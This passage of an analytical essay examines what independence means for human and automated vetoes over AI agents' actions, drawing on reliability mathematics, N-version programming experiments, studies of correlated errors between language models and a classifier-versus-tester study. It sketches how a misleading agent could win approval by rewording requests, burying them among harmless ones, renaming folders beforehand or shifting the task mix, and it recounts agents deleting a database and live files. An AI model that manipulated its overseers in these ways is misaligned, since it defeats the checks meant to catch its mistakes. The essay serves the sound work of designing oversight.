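# Notions of Independence for an Oversight Check on an AI System

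## What an oversight check is and what it can be independent of

An oversight check is any step that examines an action an AI system proposes and can stop it before it happens. The checker may be a program, a second AI system or a person. A person holds a veto if the action does not happen without their approval. Vetoes matter most for AI agents, which run commands, move files, place orders or send messages, and so can do damage without anyone else acting.

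People who rely on a person's veto over an AI expect that person to catch the AI's mistakes. This is reasonable only if the person's judgement is in some sense independent of the AI, and those who call for independent oversight seldom say which sense they mean. "Independent" can refer to at least three properties, and a check can have one without having another.

In software, a veto is usually an approval step. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around AI agents, describes software that pauses an action, shows the reviewer some context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. Developers can list in advance the actions that need review. Alternatively, the agent can request human input when it is uncertain, and a coordinating component then decides whether the request reaches a person. Because the second arrangement gives the AI some influence over whether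 the check takes place, the veto considered here is one triggered by a fixed rule.

Nobody can approve everything an agent does, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. The placement of these points matters a great deal. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out, and that an agent that asks for approval only after an irreversible act has merely notified someone.

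A veto is also narrower than human oversight as a whole, because it covers one action at one moment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks, including by retraining or redesigning it.

### The backup case

Suppose a company has only one remaining backup of its customer records. An AI agent assigned to free disk space asks an engineer to approve deleting the folder that holds it. The agent wrongly tells the engineer that the files are duplicates of data stored elsewhere and that the company will lose nothing. If the engineer approves, the backup will be permanently lost.

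The engineer can judge from the artefact, which is the action itself, in this case a delete command and the location of the folder. The engineer can also use the account, which is everything the AI says about its action, including descriptions, reasons, summaries and assurances. The statement "These files are duplicates" is part of the account. A third source is outside evidence, such as the storage provider's records, the colleague who set up the backup, or an attempt to find the supposed other copy and restore the database from it.

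The command will do the same thing whatever the agent says about it, so this artefact is more reliable than the agent's account. But it is also rather uninformative, since a folder's location does not show whether its contents exist anywhere else. An engineer in a hurry will be inclined to take that answer from the account, and current products encourage this. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), developers build agents to present their own processing on their own terms, while the person supervising is usually also trying to get work done with the same agent.

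The example is invented, but it resembles a real incident. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses, along with its volume-level backups, in a single call to the firm's cloud provider. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, there was a 30-hour outage.

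A case from September 2026 comes closer to the mistake about duplicates. A developer had asked an agent to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) explains that the test copy contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the originals. When the agent cleaned up the test copy, it followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files. About 7,300 of these were meant to be deleted, but 48,218 belonged to the developer's live work. If there had been an approval step, the agent could have sincerely described the action as clearing out a test copy. Afterwards, the version-control system on the same machine could still list thousands of file names whose contents no longer existed, so even someone who carefully checked a file listing might have been wrongly reassured.

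An engineer with a veto can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful action that the check lets through, such as deleting the last backup. A false block is a harmless action that the check stops, such as deleting files that really are duplicates. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of harmful actions, not by the number of all actions.

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 requests in a year, of which 20 are harmful. The engineer approves 5 of the 20 harmful requests and refuses 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The miss rate is 5/20, or 25 per cent, and the engineer decides correctly in 946 cases. A colleague who approves every request without reading it decides correctly in more cases, 980, but has a miss rate of 100 per cent. Refusing every request would reduce the miss rate to zero, but it would also block all 980 harmless requests and leave the agent unable to do anything.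 Gaube and colleagues have such false blocks in mind when they say that good oversight should also reduce the risks that human intervention itself introduces.

The five harmful actions that the engineer approved belong to the engineer's blind spot, which is the set of all harmful actions the engineer would approve. Nobody, including the engineer, has a complete list of these actions. The 25 per cent miss rate is the share of one year's harmful requests that fell inside the blind spot. A different agent, or the same agent with different habits, could make requests that fall inside it far more often.

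### Independent of what, and in what respect?

Formal authority to refuse does not make a judgement independent. An engineer may have a veto, for example, but always click "approve". The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, points out in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that when an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Some writers call this "quasi-automation".

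But asking for an independent engineer instead is not enough, because a person is always independent of something, in some respect. The engineer may have no ties to the company that built the agent and still depend on the agent for every fact about the files. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that, for AI models that write, defend and test software, independence belongs to a pair of roles and not to either participant, so a reviewer can be independent of one author and share the errors of another. Independence can also change within minutes. On Ghanem's analysis, a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view has already lost some independence from it.

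Three ways of filling in the relation matter for a veto.

*Uncorrelated errors* means that the checker is no more likely to err on the cases where the AI errs than on other cases. In the backup case, suppose the agent concluded that the files were duplicates because their names and sizes matched those of files on another disk. If the engineer would draw the same conclusion from the same names and sizes, even the engineer's honest approval adds very little. An engineer who distrusts file names is more useful here, even if no more accurate overall.

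*Causal separation* means that the AI has no influence on the checker's evidence, apart from the action itself. If the engineer learned about the files from a comparison table the agent compiled, the check is not causally separate, even if every entry is true. The storage provider's records meet the condition as long as the agent cannot write to them and did not choose which ones the engineer would see.

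*Robustness* means that the miss rate stays low no matter what a misleading source does within its stated powers. A misleading source is one that chooses what it says or does in order to obtain approval, regardless of the truth. An agent set on getting the backup deleted might reword the message, send the request late on a Friday among forty harmless ones, or rename the folder a week earlier so that the command looks routine. Whether the engineer would still refuse depends on what the agent is able to do, such as whether it can rename folders, which is why the definition mentions stated powers.

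The engineer may see the same request, word for word, whether the agent is honestly mistaken or misleading. But the request comes about differently in the two cases, so the engineer's past record is not equally informative about both.

### Institutional independence

Engineers used "independence" in a fourth sense long before AI agents existed. In software for spacecraft or medical devices, a separate team often carries out "independent verification and validation" to check whether the software meets its requirements and serves its intended use. A report on the practice from the National Academies Press called independence its "most misunderstood" characteristic.

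The main standard is IEEE 1012, from the engineering association of that name. The current edition, which IEEE (2025) published in August 2025, succeeds several earlier ones. An annex to the 2004 edition, from IEEE (2005), defines independence by three parameters:

- Technical independence: the checking team consists of people who did not develop the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools, or test any tools they share with the developers.
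- Managerial independence: a separate organisation is responsible for the checking. It decides what to examine and how, and reports its findings without needing the developers' consent.
- Financial independence: an organisation other than the developer controls the budget, so that nobody can starve the checkers of money when their findings are unwelcome.

These three kinds of independence come in degrees. The annex describes five arrangements, from "classical", with rigorous independence of all three kinds, to "embedded", where the checkers work alongside the developers and attend the same reviews. NASA's *SWE-141*, a page of the agency's software handbook, still uses the same three headings and excludes any company associated with the developer.

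The engineer with the backup is highly independent of the company that built the agent, because the engineer has a different employer, manager and budget. The engineer may have little independence from the team that set the agent to work, since he or she may be part of that team and share its wish for more disk space. Neither relationship is enough to establish whether the engineer would make the same mistake as the agent, has seen anything besides the agent's message, or would resist an agent trying to obtain approval.

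Institutional independence is best understood as a proxy for those other properties. The annex's case for a "fresh viewpoint" is that people close to a solution overlook subtle errors, and checkers from inside the developer's organisation may share the assumptions that hid an error. Both points concern correlated errors. The demand for separate tools and a separate understanding provides some causal separation. Freedom from managerial and financial pressure resembles robustness, but against a different threat, since it protects the checkers' jobs and budgets without settling who controls what they see. Institutional independence is useful as a proxy because an auditor can verify it from an organisation chart, but cannot inspect the checkers' blind spots directly.

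A proxy can fail to track what it stands for. Ghanem gives the example of two organisations that are technically, managerially and financially independent of each other but license the same AI model, or train their models on the same public code. Ghanem argues that both satisfy the standard but share the same blind spots. This is slightly unfair to the 2004 text, which requires tests on shared tools so that a common tool cannot mask an error. However, the text exempts off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use, and neither team would think to test a common body of training data as a tool. The objection therefore holds for training data, and it holds for a shared model unless someone treats the model as a tool that needs testing.

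### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Lawmakers have written human oversight into the EU's AI Act. Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers only "high-risk" systems, a category that includes certain uses in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that tidies a company's disks would probably fall outside it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The people who do the overseeing must be in a position, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

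- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces). The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

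The duties in Article 14 do not bind anyone yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law postponed the duties but did not change the wording of Article 14. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of their connection with regulated products. For these product-related systems, the Commission may also limit particular requirements, including Article 14, where other EU law already gives equivalent protection. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities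 must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 14 does not use the word "independent", but parts of it bear on the three notions. The clause on automation bias comes closest to addressing uncorrelated errors, since a person who relies on the system's output will tend to be wrong where the output is wrong. But it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of this tendency, not that they overcome it. The article barely addresses causal separation. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, but no clause entitles them to evidence from other sources. The article also barely addresses robustness. It mentions anomalies, malfunctions and foreseeable misuse by people, but not a system that selects its output to win approval.

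The two-person rule looks more promising. Its key word is "separately", which most naturally means that each person must reach a conclusion without simply adopting the other's. The rule does not require them to work from different material. Two officers who compare the same pair of photographs, both supplied by the system, can easily make the same mistake, and the rule does not limit how often that may happen.

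## Uncorrelated errors

Two officers who compare the same photographs may tend to make the same mistake, and an engineer may tend to approve an agent's mistaken deletions. Both tendencies are matters of probability. Engineers worked out most of the relevant mathematics in the 1980s to find out how much safety a second, separately written program adds to a first. Ghanem applies this mathematics to AI models that write and test software, and it applies to a veto with little change.

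### The covariance formula

Let x be a case, meaning one task the AI might face, together with everything about the task that affects how hard it is. Let b(x) be the probability that the AI errs on x by proposing a harmful action, and t(x) the probability that the checker would miss that action. Both are probabilities because the same AI may act differently on another run, and a human checker may be more attentive on another day. Assume that, for any given case, the random variation in the AI is independent of the random variation in the checker. The probability that a harmful action gets through on case x is then b(x)t(x).

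The escape rate is the average of this product over all cases, weighted by how often each case comes up. If E stands for such an average, the definition of covariance gives

escape rate = E[bt] = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t).

The first term is the product of the two average error rates, which is what people usually have in mind when they multiply the reliabilities of two safeguards. The covariance corrects this product. It is positive if the checker tends to be weak on the cases where the AI is weak, negative if the checker tends to be strong there, and zero if the errors are uncorrelated. Dividing the escape rate by E[b] gives the miss rate.

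The engineer approved 5 of the 20 harmful requests among a year's 1,000. Suppose 800 of the tasks were easy and 200 were hard, perhaps because the folders had misleading names. The agent errs on 0.5 per cent of the easy tasks and 8 per cent of the hard ones, which makes 4 + 16 = 20 harmful requests. The engineer would miss a harmful request on 5 per cent of the easy tasks and 30 per cent of the hard ones, or 10 per cent on average across all tasks. Multiplying the average error rates, 2 per cent by 10 per cent, predicts 2 approved harmful requests in 1,000 tasks. The actual number is 4 × 0.05 + 16 × 0.30 = 5, and the covariance between the two error rates accounts for the other three.

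Ghanem calls the observed escape rate divided by the predicted one the coincident-failure ratio. It equals 1 for uncorrelated errors, and here it is 2.5. It also equals the checker's miss rate on the AI's own errors (25 per cent) divided by its miss rate on errors planted without regard to the AI's habits (10 per cent). This matters when a company plants harmful requests to test whether its engineers catch them. If it spread the requests evenly over the tasks, it would measure a miss rate of 10 per cent, far below the 25 per cent for the AI's own errors.

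### Shared difficulty and deliberate diversity

The errors of the AI and the checker can have a positive covariance even if the two have no contact. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed this for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from the same specification and a computer takes a majority vote on the outputs. Proponents hoped that programs written by teams without contact would fail independently, as separate pieces of hardware more or less do.

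Eckhardt and Lee consider a whole population of programmers who might have taken the job. For each input x, they define the proportion of this population whose programs would fail on x. Later writers call this the difficulty function, θ(x). Now draw two programs at random, with neither draw affecting the other. The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen input is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

When two checkers have the same strengths and weaknesses, the covariance of their failures equals the variance of difficulty across inputs. This variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input that comes up in practice is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee prove that separately developed programs fail independently if and only if this condition holds. Since some parts of almost any problem are harder than others, separate development alone will almost never produce independent failures.

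*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with four possible programs and five possible inputs. One input makes up 99 per cent of the traffic, and no program fails on it. The other four are rare, but programs often fail on them. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.0000336. The true figure is 0.0037, about 110 times as high. When one program fails, the input must be one of the four rare ones, so the second program also fails with a probability of about 64 per cent.

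An AI and its checker have two different functions, b and t, instead of a single θ. Ghanem points out that the covariance still cannot be negative if both functions increase with some common difficulty. But they don't have to, since a case that is hard for the AI may be easy for its checker, or the reverse.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to cover this possibility. Suppose a manager makes two separate teams use different programming languages, design methods or testing regimes. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance. If each method is strong where the other is weak, the covariance is negative, and the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

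A colleague of the engineer might miss harmful requests on 12 per cent of the easy tasks and only 2 per cent of the hard ones. The colleague's average would be 10 per cent, the same as the engineer's, so a test with evenly planted errors could not tell the two apart. Yet only 0.8 harmful actions per 1,000 tasks would get past the colleague, compared with 5 for the engineer. The colleague's ratio is 0.4. When choosing a checker, where the errors fall can therefore matter more than how many there are.

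Forced diversity has drawbacks, however. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used it for the A320's flight control software, but Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. A veto could have a similar problem if separating the engineer from the team that set the task left the engineer without the knowledge needed to see that the task was wrong.

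### Stacked checks

Much of the appeal of adding safeguards is that the probabilities of independent failures multiply. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single safety technique that fails 1 per cent of the time with a stack of ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time, where harm results only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the stack fails with probability 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that all ten techniques always fail together, the stack fails 10 per cent of the time, as often as any one of its members and ten times as often as the single technique.

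Most real stacks will lie between full independence and complete correlation, but even a small overlap in failures can make a stack far less reliable than independence would imply. Suppose ten techniques each fail on 10 per cent of cases. If 1 case in 100 defeats all ten, and they fail independently on the rest, the stack fails about 1 per cent of the time, which is 100 million times the rate under full independence. An eleventh technique with the same weakness would barely change this, because nearly all the remaining failures are cases that defeat every technique.

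### Twenty-seven programs and their successors

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment that measured this shared blind spot in practice. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

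Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99 per cent of the inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs, roughly a tenth as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some of the mistakes behind these failures were subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. Other programs, when deciding whether three points lie on a straight line, checked for only one of the two angles that show it. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Having the programs written at two separate universities gave little protection,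 since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

The extra programs were still useful. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes among three of the programs were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some trios, however, were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, so someone who has to rely on one particular trio can't count on the average improvement. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines.

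Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models between them, and asked for a program in each of three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of these 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 of the inputs, when about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

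The most common mistake again concerned geometry. The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many computed the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of these pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

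The ratio of observed joint failures to those expected under independence depends heavily on which programs one pools. For the 13 programs in Pascal alone, Ron and colleagues observed 419 joint failures where independence predicts 2.7, a ratio of 155. The ratio for the full set is only 3.7 (429/115), but that set includes one very poor program with 10,469 failures, which raises the number of joint failures expected by chance. It would therefore be rash to conclude from the lower ratio that agents fail more independently than students.

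Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio of programs and found that the mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios. Much of this improvement comes from outvoting the same poor program, which is responsible for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 programs average about 173 failures each, so voting improves on them much less. When two members of a trio share the circle mistake, they outvote the third member's correct answer. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

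In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models to solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. For each pair of programs, they counted the tests that both failed and compared this with the number expected by chance. For example, if one program fails 5 of 30 tests and another fails 6, they would share one failure on average by chance. About 66 per cent of the pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain, rising to 72 per cent on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

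Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much the overlap reduced reliability. A single program solved its problem completely with probability 0.88, and a majority vote among five raised this to 0.91. This increase was only 44 per cent of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was 24 per cent. Changing the prompt, even to ask for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. Choosing different models helped more, but not nearly enough to make the errors independent. The study left out problems that most models solved or most failed, so the exact percentages apply to problems of medium difficulty.

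### Correlated errors between language models

A company that wants a cheap second opinion on an agent's actions may well ask another language model. The most direct evidence on whether this is wise comes from multiple-choice tests, which show whether two models that are both wrong chose the same wrong answer. If the checker makes the same mistake as the agent, its answer looks like confirmation, whereas a different mistake would at least produce a visible disagreement.

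*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on the public leaderboard Helm, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on HuggingFace's public leaderboard. On Helm, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have more options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Part of the gap probably comes from the questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. But real tasks also have tempting wrong answers, and a second check that makes the same mistake as the first model will not catch it.

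Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More worryingly, they found the same for more accurate models, even after allowing for these shared features. When they had some models judge the answers of others, the judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself, which this report calls a miss.

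Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a more refined measure. The measure takes how often two models agree, subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies, and divides by the largest possible excess. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means perfect agreement. The measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

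Goel and colleagues had nine judge models, which could not see the correct solutions, mark free-text answers from 39 models. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for the judged models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51 per cent to 41. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

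In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, by contrast, the stronger models had more distinctive failures. The least correlated pair was GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, and the failures of weak models overlapped much more. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because giving the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question is different from writing programs that fail the same test. Nogueira and colleagues also studied only twelve models, while Kim and colleagues studied hundreds. Still, the trend towards similar mistakes may not hold for every kind of task, and it may not have continued in the much stronger models released since.

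All this evidence is indirect for human vetoes. Ghanem expects a person's errors to overlap less with a model's than another model's would, because people and models learn differently and from different material. That seems plausible, but Ghanem rightly treats it as something to measure.

### Testers and a classifier

One recent study allows a measurement of error correlation, although it compares a person with an automated check, not with the AI that proposes the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in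 place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran.

The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. "Auto mode", a classifier that reviews each action automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Both caught the command in 137 cases, only the classifier did in 800, and only the tester did in 6.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
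|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The covariance formula for an AI and its checker also applies to two checks on the same harmful actions, with the checks' miss rates in place of b and t. The testers missed 86.4 per cent of the commands and the classifier missed 11.0 per cent. If the misses had been uncorrelated, the two checks would have shared about 100 misses. They shared 110, a coincident-failure ratio of 1.10, so on this measure they were very nearly independent.

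But the two columns show that the testers refused 14.6 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5.2 per cent of those it allowed. They were little more than a third as likely to catch a dangerous command when the classifier had missed it. If the misses were uncorrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses. They caught only 6. That is a small number, so the 5.2 per cent is uncertain, but the errors hardly look independent.

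Both calculations are correct. The ratio is close to 1 because the testers missed so much that it could not have been far above 1. It would have been only 1.16 even if they had approved all 116 commands that the classifier allowed, which makes 1.10 rather high. Comparing catches does not have this limitation, so it reveals a dependence that comparing misses largely hides. Anyone who claims that two checks are "nearly independent" should therefore state the measure used and its maximum possible value.

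A more important lesson for the design of a veto is that the testers caught few dangerous commands of any kind. Adding them to the classifier would have reduced the number of misses from 116 to 110, and the miss rate from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent. Even with uncorrelated errors, the miss rate would still have been about 9.5 per cent.

An imaginary reviewer might miss only 20 per cent of dangerous commands overall, but 60 per cent of those that the classifier misses. This reviewer's errors are heavily correlated with the classifier's, with a ratio of 3, yet the reviewer would catch about 46 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, nearly eight times as many as the testers did. At the other extreme is the colleague who approves every request without reading it, for whom t(x) is always 1. Since t never varies, the covariance is exactly zero, so under the definition this person's errors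 are uncorrelated with the AI's, even though the veto is worthless. Uncorrelated errors are useful only in a checker who already has a reasonably low miss rate.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. So t depends on when a request arrives as well as on what it contains. This decline pushes the coincident-failure ratio towards 1. For a tester who refuses only 5 per cent of commands, the ratio cannot exceed about 1.05, even if the tester misses every command the classifier misses. A company that monitored only this ratio could therefore mistake its reviewers' declining attention for growing independence.

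One reason for caution about the study is that Anthropic published it to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. Another is that people protecting their own files might be more careful than paid testers in an artificial environment. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would presumably have been harder to catch. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's article, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe, but points out that the classifier would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

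### One distribution of cases

The averages in the covariance formula and the figures in these experiments all depend on the distribution of cases used. Littlewood and colleagues stress that testing ordinary software in one environment does not show how reliable it will be in another. The classifier, for example, missed 11 per cent of the commands in the study with testers. On synthetic attacks that the firm Apollo Research had designed to defeat it, it missed 12 per cent, and 7 per cent after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic warns against taking the 7 per cent as the miss rate on real traffic.

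Correlation also depends on the input distribution. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, programs shared more failures on edge cases than on ordinary inputs, so a test with few edge cases would have made the programs look more independent than they were.

A change in the mix of tasks can also make correlated errors uncorrelated, as the engineer's example shows. Suppose the agent and the engineer stay the same, but all 1,000 of next year's tasks are hard. The agent now errs on 8 per cent of the tasks and the engineer would miss 30 per cent of the errors, with no variation between cases. The covariance falls to zero and the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1, but the number of harmful actions that get through rises from 5 to 24. An agent that selects its own requests may be able to change the mix in this way.

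## Causal separation of information sources

The covariance formula measures how much the errors of an AI and its checker overlap, but not what causes the overlap, and the right remedy depends on the cause. An engineer might approve an agent's mistaken deletion because the engineer believed the agent's message, because both relied on the same file names, or because both had learned the same rule of thumb. Withholding the message would help only in the first case.

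### Causal graphs and common causes

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, each standing for the direct influence of one variable on another. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point. In the backup case, arrows run from the file names to both the agent's judgement and the engineer's. If the engineer also reads the agent's message, a chain of arrows runs from the agent's judgement through the message to the engineer's.

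The file names are a common cause, meaning a factor that influences both judgements. In a 1956 book, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two events occur together more often than chance predicts, then either one causes the other or they have a common cause. His example is a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds numbers to the example. The food is tainted on 10 per cent of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17 per cent of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9 per cent of nights, but both are ill on 7.3 per cent.

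Among the nights with tainted food, however, the illnesses are independent. Learning that the leading man is ill leaves the leading lady's chance of illness at 80 per cent. Among the other nights, the illnesses are also independent, and her chance stays at 10 per cent. In Reichenbach's terminology, the state of the food "screens off" one illness from the other. This requires holding every common cause fixed. If the actors also shared a freezing dressing room, their illnesses would still be correlated among the nights with tainted food.

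Philosophers have proposed counterexamples to the common cause principle, most famously from quantum mechanics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of the others raise questions about the principle's scope but do not refute it outright. It is a reasonable guide for cases involving engineers and file names. It also explains Eckhardt and Lee's result, because in their model the input is the common cause of both programs' failures.

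### Four kinds of independent opinion

In *Independent Opinions*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) use causal graphs to work out what it means for several people to judge a question independently. Opinions are causally independent if none of them influences another. They are probabilistically independent if learning one gives no information about the others. Causally independent opinions can still be probabilistically dependent, because they may have common causes. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore distinguish four probabilistic conditions, which differ in what one holds fixed. They call the correct answer the "state".

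- Unconditional independence holds nothing fixed. It usually fails for competent people. If one juror thinks the defendant guilty, guilt becomes more likely, and so does a second juror's "guilty". But it can hold when opinions have no common cause. Suppose two suspects will meet only if both leave home at noon, and a different agent watches each suspect. Arrows run from each suspect's departure to the meeting and to the opinion of the agent watching that suspect. Nothing has arrows to both opinions.
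- State-conditional independence holds the correct answer fixed. In its graph, arrows run from the defendant's guilt or innocence to each juror's opinion, and the jurors have no other influence in common.
- Common-cause-conditional independence holds every common cause fixed. Suppose sunny weather makes all the jurors more lenient. The graph then has arrows to each opinion from the weather as well as from the defendant's guilt, and one must fix both.
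- Problem-conditional independence holds fixed every common cause and also the correct answer, even if the correct answer influences nobody. Suppose the jurors learn that the defendant bought cyanide. The purchase has arrows to every juror's opinion and to the murder, since it makes poisoning easier, but no arrow runs from the murder to the opinions.

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that common-cause-conditional independence holds whenever no opinion influences another and the probabilities fit the graph. Problem-conditional independence needs a further condition, which fails in the example of the two agents watching the suspects. Suppose the meeting does not take place, but the first agent expects it. The first suspect must have left home, so the second must have stayed in, which makes the second agent's belief predictable. Fixing the correct answer therefore creates a correlation between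 the agents' beliefs that did not exist before.

State-conditional independence is the condition that matters most for miss rates. A miss rate is calculated only over harmful actions, so it already holds the correct answer fixed. If two people must both approve an action and their opinions satisfy this condition, multiplying their miss rates gives the rate at which both miss. But the causal requirement is severe, because the facts must be the only common cause of their opinions. Two engineers who read the same message from an agent do not meet it. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the circumstances that justify this classical assumption are "quite special and of limited real-world significance".

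### More readers of the same report

The independence assumption became classical through a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the group grows. By this reasoning, a company could make approval as reliable as it liked by adding reviewers.

Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's premises with more realistic ones. On easy problems, the shared evidence and circumstances lead people towards the truth, and each person is right with probability p, which is above one half. Other problems are hard, usually because the shared evidence is misleading, and each person is right with probability 1 − p. Opinions are independent given the problem. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority then converges to the probability that the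 problem is easy, rather than to 1.

Suppose that 90 per cent of an agent's reports are sound and the rest are misleading, and that each reader judges correctly 80 per cent of the time from a sound report and 20 per cent of the time from a misleading one. One reader is right in 74 per cent of cases, a majority vote of three in 82 per cent and a majority vote of eleven in 89 per cent. No group, however large, gets above 90 per cent, because additional readers compensate for each other's lapses of attention but cannot correct a misleading report.

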